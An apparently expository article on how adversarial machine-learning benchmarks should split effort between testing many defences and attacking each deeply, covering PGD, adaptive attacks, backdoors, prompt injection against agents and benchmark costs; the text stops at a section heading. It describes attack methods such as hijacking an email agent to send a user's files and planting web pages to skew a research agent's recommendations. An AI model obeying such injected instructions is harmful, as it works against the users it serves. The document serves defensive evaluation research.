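# Many defences or deep attacks: dividing effort in adversarial machine-learning benchmarks

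## What a benchmark of defences measures

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on machine-learning systems and ways to withstand them. These attacks exploit the statistical, data-driven nature of the systems, so they add to the security problems that all software has. A defence is a method meant to keep a model behaving correctly under attack, such as a different way of training or a filter on the inputs. Researchers publish a great many defences. In *SoK*, a survey of how researchers test them, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) analysed 183 papers on one type of attack alone.

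A benchmark of defences is meant to separate the strong ones from the weak. Its designers pick a set, attack each defence under common rules and publish the scores. Their computing time and expert hours are limited, so they can attack many defences lightly, or a few with attacks built for each. The right choice depends on how much evidence a score provides about a defence.

### The three problems

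An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard case, the attacker changes the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts a person would not notice, and an image classifier labels it "dog". Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies these attacks as "evasion". They take place after training and leave the model unchanged.

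A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. In the simplest version, the attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to a fraction of the training images and relabels them with a class the attacker has chosen. The trained model classifies ordinary images normally but gives the attacker's class when the trigger appears. Defenders can clean the training data or change the training procedure, but nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues analysed are applied to the model after training.

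*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks of language models from prompt injections by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round the intentions of the model's designer, usually to obtain harmful content. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by hiding instructions in material that the model will read. Prompt injection matters most for agents, language models that can act through tools such as email. For example, an agent summarising someone's inbox may read a message containing instructions to send the user's files to a stranger. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this agent hijacking.

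### Threat models, attacks and scores

Every defence needs a threat model, which is a statement of what it is supposed to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be to cause any wrong answer or one in particular. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker can inspect the whole model, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Capabilities cover how much of the input the attacker may change.

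A break is a demonstrated attack that defeats a defence within its own threat model. If the designers promised robustness to changes of up to 8 steps per colour value, an attack that changes colour values by 20 steps may be worth knowing about, but it is not a break. Carlini and colleagues also argue that the attacker should know how the defence works, since nobody can count on keeping an algorithm secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this principle for military ciphers in 1883.

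Testers fix a static attack in advance and run it unchanged against every defence. They design or optimise an adaptive attack against the particular defence under test. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses both. Its static attacker uses a default pop-up and landing page, while its adaptive attacker can query each defended agent for up to ten rounds and refine the attack based on the agent's responses.

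Attacks developed for a specific target can succeed far more often than existing ones. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection: Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The static attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful injection presented the malicious task as a prerequisite for the user's own task, which a reminder of the user's task does not rule out. CAISI's *Technical Blog* on agent hijacking, first released in January 2025, has a similar result for an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model long since replaced by newer ones. The strongest existing attack succeeded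 11% of the time, and the strongest attack developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

Two scores recur in these benchmarks. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Neither means much without clean accuracy, the model's accuracy when nobody is attacking, because a defence can block an attack by ruining the model. On ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs, Abad and colleagues found that several backdoor defences left a classifier getting almost every image wrong. Attack success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. CAISI's average over five tasks rose from 57% to 80% when the testers attempted each attack 25 times.

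### How the standard attack works

The usual starting point against image classifiers is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss function, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the procedure, which for a limit on the change to each pixel goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
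2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would push the classifier towards a mistake.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the harmful direction.
4. Pull any pixel that has moved beyond the limit back to it. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat, perhaps 40 times or perhaps 1,000, and check whether the classifier now gets the image wrong.

In symbols, xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))), where xᵢ is the image after i steps, y its correct label, L the loss and α the step size.

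PGD takes little compute and often works, but it depends on the gradient showing which changes to the image will raise the loss. A defence from 2020 called k-Winners-Take-All was designed to make the gradient unreliable. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the image can make the loss jump, and the gradient doesn't predict those jumps. The designers reported a robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 for a version that they had also trained on attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps where the designers had used 40, and it still seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at every step, which smooths out the jumps, and robust accuracy fell to 0.16%.

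### Why a result is one-sided

The difference between 50.0% and 0.16% came from changing the attack on the same defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the asymmetry behind this: one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, so a failed attack does not prove that the defence works.

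An input is truly robust if no allowed change to it fools the model. A test tries only some of those changes, so the inputs that survive it include every truly robust one and any whose weak spot the attack missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and each further attack either lowers it or leaves it unchanged. A defence that the benchmark's attacks did not break is a survivor. It is a false survivor if a stronger attack within the same threat model would break it, and false survivors cannot be identified from the benchmark's own results. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) complain that a high score on the standard test for image classifiers may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, with no way to tell which from the score.

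A robust model and a model tested only with a weak attack can both score very high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks on some fifty models. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under an improved PGD with the usual loss function, but 0.00% under the same method with a different loss function. Testing on more random inputs does not make up for a weak attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

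A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof. Croce and Hein attacked one classifier of handwritten digits whose designers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. Few defences allow such a proof, because the network generally has to be built with the proof in mind. The proof also covers only the images examined.

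The upper bound holds only if the attacks really succeeded, so Nasr and colleagues checked theirs by hand for any that had only fooled the scoring. Randomness also complicates the bound. Tramèr and colleagues found one defence that misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the model misclassified it. Finally, the bound applies to the model tested, which may implement the idea behind the defence poorly. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and think they probably underestimated several as a result.

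### Scoring several attacks together

Most benchmarks run more than one attack and must combine the results. Suppose a benchmark runs three attacks on ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly before any attack. A cross means that the attack made the model misclassify the image.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
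| Attack A | × | × | × | × | · | · | · | · | · | · | 60% |
| Attack B | · | · | × | × | × | × | × | · | · | · | 50% |
| Attack C | × | · | · | · | · | · | · | × | · | · | 80% |
| Any of the three | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | · | · | 20% |

The average over the attacks is 63%. The best single attack, B, gives 50%. The per-input worst case, which counts an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it, gives 20%.

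Only the 20% figure measures security, because an attacker who wants image 8 misclassified will use attack C, however poorly C performs on other images. Under a white-box threat model, the attacker can try all three attacks on a private copy and submit whichever result works. The 50% figure applies to an attacker who must use one method for every image, and the 63% figure to one who picks the method at random. Averaging also lets weak attacks improve the score. Adding an attack D that never succeeds would raise the average to 72.5% and leave the other two figures unchanged. DEEPSEC, an early benchmark of image-classifier defences, averaged in this way.

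Real results show the same pattern, though less evenly. When Croce and Hein tested a version of k-Winners-Take-All, their four attacks, run separately, left robust accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%. The 79.28% is the model's clean accuracy, so that attack achieved nothing. The average is 43%, the best single attack gives 20.44%, and the per-input worst case is 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% that the defence's designers had reported.

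The gap between the last two methods is usually small, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, and my invented table exaggerates it.

Among the deterministic classifiers in Croce and Hein's main results, the gap between the per-input count and the best single attack barely exceeds two percentage points. But the best attack differs from model to model, so testers have to run them all to find it, and computing the per-input count then requires no further attacks. The count is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Four fixed attacks left k-Winners-Take-All at 18.50% accuracy, and the attack that Tramèr and colleagues built for it left a similar version at almost zero.

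### Breadth, depth and settings coverage

A benchmark can grow in three ways. Breadth is the number of defences it tests. Depth is the effort spent attacking each defence, in computation, queries and expert time. Settings coverage is the number of datasets, models and attack types used to test each defence. All three add to the number of runs, so they are easy to confuse, and it is hard to tell from a large total which of them a benchmark has.

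Abad and colleagues, for example, tested about 15 backdoor defences against five published attacks, using three datasets, four model architectures and several rates of poisoned training data, for a total of 2,798 successful runs. Their experiments had moderate breadth and covered a wide range of settings, but had very little depth, because every defence faced the same five attacks and nobody redesigned an attack to get round a particular defence. In their guidelines, they recommend always testing against an adaptive attacker.

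Testing on several datasets exposed a failure that no amount of extra attack effort on handwritten digits would have revealed. A defence called PDB kept attack success below 10% on the digits, with clean accuracy around 99%, but failed completely on ImageNet-1K. A fourth or fifth dataset would still not have shown what an attacker could do after reading PDB's code.

Tramèr and colleagues' work on k-Winners-Take-All is at the opposite extreme, covering one dataset, one limit on the size of the change, and two trained models. Their final attack averaged 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or two million gradient computations per image. Computation was only part of the effort, since running ordinary PGD for ten times as long had barely helped. Before they could use the extra gradients effectively, they had to plot the loss around a few images and work out why PGD was failing.

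## Deciding what question the benchmark should answer

Using two million gradient computations per image is reasonable for showing that k-Winners-Take-All fails, but it is a poor way to find out whether the defence beats a dozen rivals. Carlini and colleagues argue more generally that the reason for a study should determine its method. Someone protecting a spam filter whose attackers cannot see inside the model needs a different test from someone measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision system. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to state whether a paper serves real-world security or scientific understanding, and readers to judge it on that basis.

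A benchmark of defences usually sets out to answer one of five questions.

| Question | Breadth | Depth | Cheapest study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this defence broken? | One defence | Enough to find one sound break | One attack within the defence's threat model |
| Are published evaluations reliable? | A handful to show a problem, a sample to show how common it is | Enough to expose a weak test | Rerun the original attacks on models with a known weakness |
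| Which defence is best? | Every candidate | Comparable for all of them | Two defences, one set of tasks, an equally well-fitted attack on each |
| What share of published defences hold up? | A representative sample | Enough to break most of those that can be broken | A random draw, stopping work on each defence at its first break |
| Which defence should a developer deploy? | The few realistic options | That of the expected attacker | Adaptive attacks on those options in the real system, with their costs recorded |

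### Is this defence broken?

One verified break is enough to refute a defence's claim of robustness, and finding it can take very little work. Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, appeared at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading security conference. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced its apparent strength to a bug in the designers' evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

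The designers then changed the defence, and Carlini broke the new version by altering one more line. They changed it twice more. He broke one of these versions by disabling a line during the attack, and the other by adding a minus sign to one of the attack's settings. Each break showed only that one version of the code was vulnerable, so a benchmark has to freeze the code before the attacks begin.

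After a failed attack, a tester can report only how much effort the defence withstood. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

### Are published evaluations reliable?

Here the tester is studying somebody else's experiment and may not need a new attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) slightly modified defended networks so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example. Any adequate attack should then succeed. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack in the original evaluation failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke the defences passed it. Failing the test shows only that the attack was too weak, so the defence might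 still be good, although these defences were not.

Tramèr and colleagues put more work into the same question by building new attacks on thirteen defences. They say their main goal was to judge whether each original evaluation was appropriate, and they accept that other versions of the defences' techniques may improve robustness. Nasr and colleagues likewise warn that their figures should not be read as a ranking of the defences they broke.

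Reading the papers without running anything takes even less work. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed research on language models and security for known methodological pitfalls. Of the pitfalls its reviewers judged at least likely to be present, the papers themselves discussed only 15.71%. An audit like this can cover many papers, but it can't establish how much a pitfall changed a result.

A stronger attack would not expose every unreliable result either. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines a guardrail, an added safeguard credited with making a language model refuse harmful requests. With the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, the guardrail had a significant benefit in either three of four test conditions or none, depending on which text filled an internal slot. The error was in what the guardrail could read during scoring. A benchmark meant to test reliability therefore has to cover the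 scoring as well as the attacks.

### Which defence is best?

A ranking of tested defences usually compares upper bounds on their robust accuracy. If defence A has 60% robust accuracy after an hour of standard attacks, and defence B has 45% after an expert has spent a week attacking it, B may well be stronger.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that on one small language model, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, three of the defences that had looked strongest against static attacks.

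Attacking defences in comparable depth also requires comparable knowledge of each one. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had the paper and the implementation. A benchmark could easily rank defences in the wrong order if it gave attackers such details for only some of them.

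Public leaderboards for image classifiers made defences comparable partly by restricting which ones could enter. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), they used common attack settings and prohibited defences that were hard to evaluate, such as those relying on randomness. The resulting ranking is fairer but covers only defences that standard attacks can evaluate.

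Unequal attack depth does no harm in one case. If a proof guarantees that defence A keeps at least 60% robust accuracy, and an attack of any strength has pushed defence B below 60% on the same images and threat model, then A is better and no further attack can reverse the order. Such proofs are rare, so most rankings depend on attacking each defence with comparable effort.

### What share of published defences hold up?

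By early 2025, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs*, researchers had used adaptive attacks to bypass more than 50 defences published at top machine-learning venues. We can't infer from this count what share of all defences would fail, because the researchers chose their own targets and Zimmermann and colleagues put the number of proposed defences in the hundreds. Tramèr and colleagues reported every defence they had initially selected, which kept them from dropping inconvenient cases, but the thirteen they chose are not necessarily representative of the rest.

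Even with a representative sample, a benchmark will overestimate how many defences are robust if its attacks are too weak. Suppose that 10 out of 100 defences are robust, and that the benchmark's attacks break 70% of the other 90. The attacks break 63 defences and leave 37, of which 27 are not robust. The benchmark's estimate is therefore 37%, when the true figure is 10%. Testing 1,000 similar defences with the same attacks would reduce the sampling error, but the estimate would still be close to 37%.

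In one respect, this question takes less work to answer than a ranking. The tester needs only a yes or no for each defence, so they can stop attacking a defence once it has clearly failed, without finding out whether its robust accuracy is 12% or 3%. The time saved can go to the defences that have not failed, since that is where the errors are.

### Which defence should a developer deploy?

A defence that a determined expert can break can still be worth deploying. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tried, but they still consider detectors a useful, limited component because detectors are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. How deeply a benchmark needs to test a defence depends on who is likely to attack it and how much harm a successful attack would do.

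The candidate defences also have to suit the application. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine configurations of a system that held secrets, using more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only output filtering, in which ordinary application code checks each response before the user sees it, held up, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence for somebody guarding a secret, but it does not cover an agent that an attacker could trick into deleting files.

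A defence can make the system worse for its ordinary users, so attack success is only part of the decision. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, tested four defences on agents that search the web over several rounds and write a report. The attacker planted pages promoting an invented measure of product quality on which the attacker's product ranked first. Without a defence, agents running on two language models recommended that product in 20.0% of runs.

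A prompt telling the agent to cross-check its sources cut this to 8.8%. But when there was no attack, the same prompt made the agent choose the best product less often (in 86.2% of runs, down from 100%), mostly because it declined to choose any product. A detector for hidden instructions did not help against this attack, which contained none, and raised the agent's token use by about 69%.

Defences that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model have a similar problem. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a small test of one such defence, in which attack success stayed low, at 2.6%, under an adaptive attack. The paper also cites a separate benchmark in which one of these defences, Progent, blocked too much in realistic tasks. A deployment study therefore has to count completed work, delays and requests for the user's approval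 as well as successful attacks.

### Do defences carry an unfair burden?

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that researchers judge attacks and defences by unequal standards. An attack paper can succeed with what Zhang calls an existential claim, by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. Zhang describes defence claims as implicitly universal, because a defence has to work across many models, datasets and attacker adaptations while keeping the model useful and efficient.

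Zhang thinks this discourages work on defences, and supports the broader case with a count of papers. Sixteen surveys of AI security cite 644 distinct attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. This is weak evidence about burdens of proof, because the count reflects what the survey writers chose to cite, as Zhang acknowledges, and the most lopsided surveys are organised around a type of attack. In the same data, the large machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML have more defence papers than attack papers, although defenders there face the same burden of proof.

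Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, had already argued that the asymmetry comes from security itself, since a system that has never failed may still fail. If this is right, reviewers did not create the burden and cannot remove it.

Herley's argument addresses only part of Zhang's complaint. Security means withstanding attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but a defence has to work on many models and datasets only if its designers or their reviewers state the claim that broadly. A designer who claims that a filter protects one model, on one task, against one kind of attacker needs evidence only for that case, although one successful attack within those limits still refutes the claim.

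Attackers also have more to prove when they claim more. Showing that a new attack beats existing ones requires a fair comparison, just as ranking defences does. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that tests of attacks on image classifiers often have methodological flaws, and proposes a common protocol for comparing them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that its attack was hard to compare with earlier adaptive ones because reproducible implementations were lacking. However, a smaller claim is often enough for an attacker.

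The asymmetry does not apply to some narrow defence claims, because a proof or a finite experiment can establish them. RobustRAG, a defence for models that answer questions from retrieved documents, produces a separate answer from each document and then combines them. Its robustness is provable as long as the attacker controls only a limited number of the documents. A claim about a fixed attacker can be just as definite, because a benchmark can measure how often that attacker, with 150 queries, succeeds on a given set of tasks.

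But a narrow claim may leave out the attacks people care about. Luo and colleagues point out that RobustRAG's guarantee covers a single round of retrieval, whereas research agents search repeatedly. Cryptographers met the same difficulty in the 1990s with DFC, a candidate for the Advanced Encryption Standard. Its submitters offered a proof of security against some forms of attack under a certain mathematical model. The US government's *Status Report on the First Round* of that competition describes attacks from outside the model on reduced versions of the cipher.

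Rando and colleagues explain that useful limits on attacks are hard to define for language models, because almost any text might be an attack on a chatbot and there is no obvious counterpart to the limit on pixel changes used for images. For scientific work, they recommend smaller problems with formal definitions. A benchmark designer can follow that advice by writing down exactly what each defence is supposed to withstand before deciding how many defences to test.

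### A field that is both narrow and shallow

Luo and colleagues ran their experiment as part of a November 2026 survey of security research on deep research agents and related search systems. Of the 34 studies that met their criteria, only 5 mainly proposed a defence and only 14 tested any defence. Eight of those 14 relied on prompts or surface-level detection, which existing attacks have bypassed. Almost none of the 14 optimised an attack against a defence that the attacker knew about.

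The field has therefore tested few defences and tested them lightly. The results cannot support a ranking either, because the 34 studies use more than ten incompatible measures of success, on collections ranging from a few web pages to more than 70,000. This is partly because the field is young, as 29 of the studies first appeared in 2025 or later. But the light testing did not come from spreading effort over many defences, since few were tested.

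A first adaptive test need not take much work. Luo and colleagues proposed a defence called provenance tagging, which marks pages that the agent found only by following up a term from a single website. It reduced the attacker's success from 20.0% to 15.0%. They then replaced one of the attacker's three pages so that two websites mentioned the invented measure of quality. Against this version of the attack, the defence reduced success only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

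Researchers have to trade breadth against depth only once their benchmark uses its budget efficiently. Those who have run a few fixed attacks on one or two defences can often add a simple adaptive attack without testing fewer defences.

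## Working out what the tests will cost

A designer can estimate before the first run how much room the budget leaves for adaptive attacks. The total cost of a benchmark is roughly

C = D × [S + K × (T + A) × R]

where D is the number of defences, S the labour of getting one defence to run, K the number of settings, T the cost of training a model in one setting, A the effort of attacking it, and R the number of times the testers repeat each run. D is the benchmark's breadth, K its settings coverage and A its depth.

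Suppose testers take ten defences, spend three working days setting up each one, and run three repeats in each of 20 settings. Each repeat takes two GPU-hours of training (hours on one graphics processor, the chip that does most machine-learning computation) and one of attack. The total is 30 days of labour and 1,800 GPU-hours. Doubling the number of settings would double the computation and leave the labour unchanged, while doubling the number of defences would double both. Running the attack for four times as long would only double the computation, because training would still take two GPU-hours.

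### The terms of the formula

Set-up labour is easy to underestimate. Someone has to find the code, install the outdated software it relies on and check that it reproduces the published result. Most of the defence code that *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) collected did not work after a few hours of such effort. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier audit in which researchers spent over eight person-years checking 744 papers on AI and security. Only 298 came with code or other materials, and the auditors got 46% of those to run.

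Eight person-years is about 1,760 working days, or six days for each of the 298. That figure is probably too high, since the auditors also spent time on papers without code, but it includes no time for attacks. Heye and colleagues then gave the installation work to an AI agent, which succeeded with 28% of the packages that people had managed to run. Newer coding agents would probably do better, so S may well shrink.

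The number of settings grows by multiplication. Three datasets and four models make 12 settings, and testing five types of attack in each makes 60. The number of defences can grow in a similar way if a benchmark also tests them in combination. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) prepared 11 tools for making models more secure, private or fair, which gave them about 700 combinations to test. They reduced the computation by saving intermediate results, so that combinations with the same early steps did not repeat those steps.

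Training can account for none of the cost or most of it. For evasion attacks, testers can often download the defended model already trained by its designers. Attackers insert backdoors during training, so each combination of dataset, architecture, trigger and amount of poisoned data needs its own model. Defences that clean up a finished model can all start from the same poisoned one. If they do, the testers train it only once, and the formula's total is too high. Defences that change the training procedure each need a separate training run.

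Attack effort consists of designing an attack and running it. Testers have to run the attack for every setting and every repeat, but they mostly design it only once per defence, so the design labour belongs next to S in the formula. A benchmark that uses only static attacks needs almost no design work for each extra defence, which is why it can include so many defences.

Repeats matter because training is partly random, and so are some defences. They cost no extra labour once the code runs.

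### What a broad backdoor study cost

In their November 2025 backdoor study, Abad and colleagues report in unusual detail how much work their tests took. They tested about 15 of the 183 defences in their survey (the paper gives both 15 and 16 as the number, and lists 16 names). Five attacks, four model architectures, three datasets and four poisoning rates (the share of training images altered) make 240 settings per defence, not counting the runs without an attack.

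Some combinations were impossible. The Narcissus attack leaves the labels correct, so it can poison only images of the attacker's chosen class. ImageNet-1K has so many classes that poisoning every image in one class still falls short of the poisoning rates used for the other attacks.

The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of GPU time, or about an hour and a half each. Three defences did not finish within 10 hours, some runs on ImageNet-1K hit a 24-hour limit, and others failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. The 170 days exclude the runs that timed out and all the time used by two of the defences, Neural Cleanse and Unicorn.

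The whole study used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. The reported experiments account for about 78% of those computing credits, and preparation and mistakes for the rest, so a designer should allow at least a quarter more than the planned runs require. Even the planned runs are hard to estimate from the literature, because only about 5% of the surveyed papers report how long their defence takes. It is therefore worth timing each defence on the largest dataset before settling the list.

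### What the computation bought

Covering more settings was worth the money. Section 1 described how PDB handled handwritten digits but failed on ImageNet-1K, and other defences changed places just as sharply. NAD, which tries to erase backdoors from a trained model, kept an average clean accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-100 when 5% of the training images were poisoned, but only 0.1% on ImageNet-1K. Metasift, which picks out a clean part of the training data, kept 12.2% on CIFAR-100 and 71.1% on ImageNet-1K, where it was the only defence that stopped the attacks without ruining the model. A benchmark using only one of these datasets would have put one defence far ahead of the other, depending on which dataset it used.

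Some of this may come from the default hyperparameters (adjustable options) in each defence's published code, which the designers presumably chose to suit their own experiments. Tuning every defence for every dataset would test the underlying ideas more fairly, but trying just five configurations in each setting would take about 850 days of computation.

To check how stable the results were, they also ran one setting ten times. Clean accuracy barely changed for most defences, but attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. They recommend that every evaluation include repeated runs. Their main experiments allow only about one run per setting, so small differences between defences in any one setting mean little.

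They also concede that their selection could be called cherry-picked, since they tested 15 of 183 defences and left out many that might be excellent. The two obvious improvements are to test all the defences and to repeat every run ten times. The estimates below scale up the original figures and use the six days of set-up labour per defence from the earlier audit.

| | Original study | All 183 defences, same settings | Original defences, ten repeats |
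|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 2,798 | about 34,100 | about 28,000 |
| GPU time | 170 days | about 2,070 days | about 1,700 days |
| Set-up labour | about 90 days | about 1,100 days | about 90 days |
| Adaptive attacks | none | none | none |

A laboratory with 100 GPUs could do the computation for all 183 defences in three weeks, but the labour would still take one person about five years. This work would not include any adaptive attacks.

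Abad and colleagues suggest a public list of baseline results that every new paper would have to report, which would increase breadth with less compute. Papers now typically compare a new defence with five or six older ones, which the researchers often rerun themselves. Each defence takes about 11 GPU-days on this set of settings, so testing a new one alongside five old ones takes 68 GPU-days. With a trusted list, only the new defence would need testing, which would take about 11 GPU-days.

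The saving depends on everyone using the same settings and attacks. When someone invents a stronger attack, the old results overstate how robust the defences are, and somebody has to run the new attack on every defence on the list. The list would therefore need a maintainer with a budget, and the community would have to agree to use it.

### Why slow defences are expensive to test

The backdoor study needed a lot of compute mostly because it had so many runs. Testing a single defence can also take a lot of compute if the defence is slow to run. The clearest examples are purification defences, which clean each image before the classifier sees it. Many of them use a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in many small steps. The defence adds noise to the image to drown out the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model then removes the noise.

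*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such defence takes over 60 minutes to process 100 images on a consumer GPU, while the classifier alone takes half a second. A user runs the defence once per image, but a PGD attack has to run the whole cleaning process at every step and then compute the gradient back through it. Because the cleaning is random, the attack also averages the gradient over several runs at each step. With 200 steps and 20 runs per step, a common choice, each image needs 4,000 passes through the defence. One experiment of this kind in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) took almost ten days on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

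Räber and colleagues attacked a weakened version of the defence that used only nine diffusion steps. Two A100s took two days to attack 64 images, which is 16 images per GPU per day. At that rate, the 50,000 ImageNet images they used for most of their other experiments would take more than eight years on one GPU. They left diffusion-based image compression out of the study and did not repeat their experiments with different random seeds because both would have required too much computation.

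The time needed deters a real attacker much less than it deters someone running a benchmark. At sixteen images a day, each image takes an hour and a half, and an attacker may need only one. If a benchmark drops a defence because attacking it takes too long, it should list the defence as untested. Otherwise, readers may assume the defence is strong because no successful attack is reported.

#### Cheaper attacks and smaller samples

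Testers have tried to save computation by approximating the gradient, but this can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tested a purification defence that cleans each image in 1,500 steps. The usual shortcut runs the defence normally but computes the gradient as if the defence left the image unchanged. The defence had a robust accuracy of 49.8% under an attack that used this shortcut, and 6.08% under one that used the exact gradient.

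The exact gradient had been impractical because the standard method stores every intermediate image, and the GPU ran out of memory after 150 of the 1,500 steps. Du and colleagues keep the intermediate images outside the GPU and recompute each step when the gradient calculation reaches it. This keeps GPU memory use constant but doubles the attack's running time. At 13 minutes per image, attacking their 510 test images takes about four and a half days.

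Testing on fewer images is a much safer way to save computation. Du and colleagues used 510 CIFAR-10 images and 100 from ImageNet, and *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) used 512, citing the computation that adaptive attacks require. With 510 randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error on robust accuracy is at most about 4 percentage points. Using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would reduce it to 1 point but take 20 times the computation. The approximate gradient gave a result that was wrong by 44 points, and more images would not have corrected it. But a small sample cannot separate two defences that are 3 points apart, and with 100 images the margin can reach 10 points.

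Repeats can also take less time. Once an attack has finished, testers can save the altered images and pass them through a randomised defence repeatedly. Du and colleagues did this 50 times per image in 27 seconds, instead of rerunning the 13-minute attack. In three trials on 60 images against a diffusion defence, measured robust accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with a single pass, and from 55% to 58% with 50. Repeated passes remove most of the noise from the defence's randomness, but a new search might still have found better attacks.

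The benchmark's rules can also reduce the compute needed for testing. *ADBM* (2024) reports that extra cleaning steps may not make diffusion purification more robust, and that an exact-gradient attack on a five-step version takes about as much compute as Croce and Hein's standard set of four attacks. A benchmark could ask designers to submit a fast version of their defence along with the full one. Breaking the fast version would help testers decide whether to spend several GPU-weeks on the full one, though it would not prove that the full one is broken.

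### Expert time

Experts have to come up with the idea for an attack, and more GPUs can't replace that work. The time it takes varies enormously. Breaking Sabre took a one-line code correction, while breaking k-Winners-Take-All required diagnosing why PGD failed on it. A benchmark designer can limit the expert time spent on each defence but can't predict how much time breaking it will take.

Some of the effort will produce nothing. Räber and colleagues trained a second, faster network to imitate the diffusion defence, hoping to use its gradients for the attack. This took about 2,000 GPU-hours. Accuracy was 69% on the attacked images, compared with 68% on the originals, so the attack had not worked. They suspect the network could not capture how much the defence's output varies from one pass to the next. The failure is weak evidence that the defence is strong, since their exact-gradient attack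 on the nine-step version succeeded.

Expert time also limits breadth more strictly than computation does. If a benchmark allows one week per defence, 15 defences take one expert 15 weeks and 183 take about three and a half years. Hiring more experts helps, but they will differ in skill, and a defence may look strong because a less skilled expert attacked it.

### Why language models raise the cost

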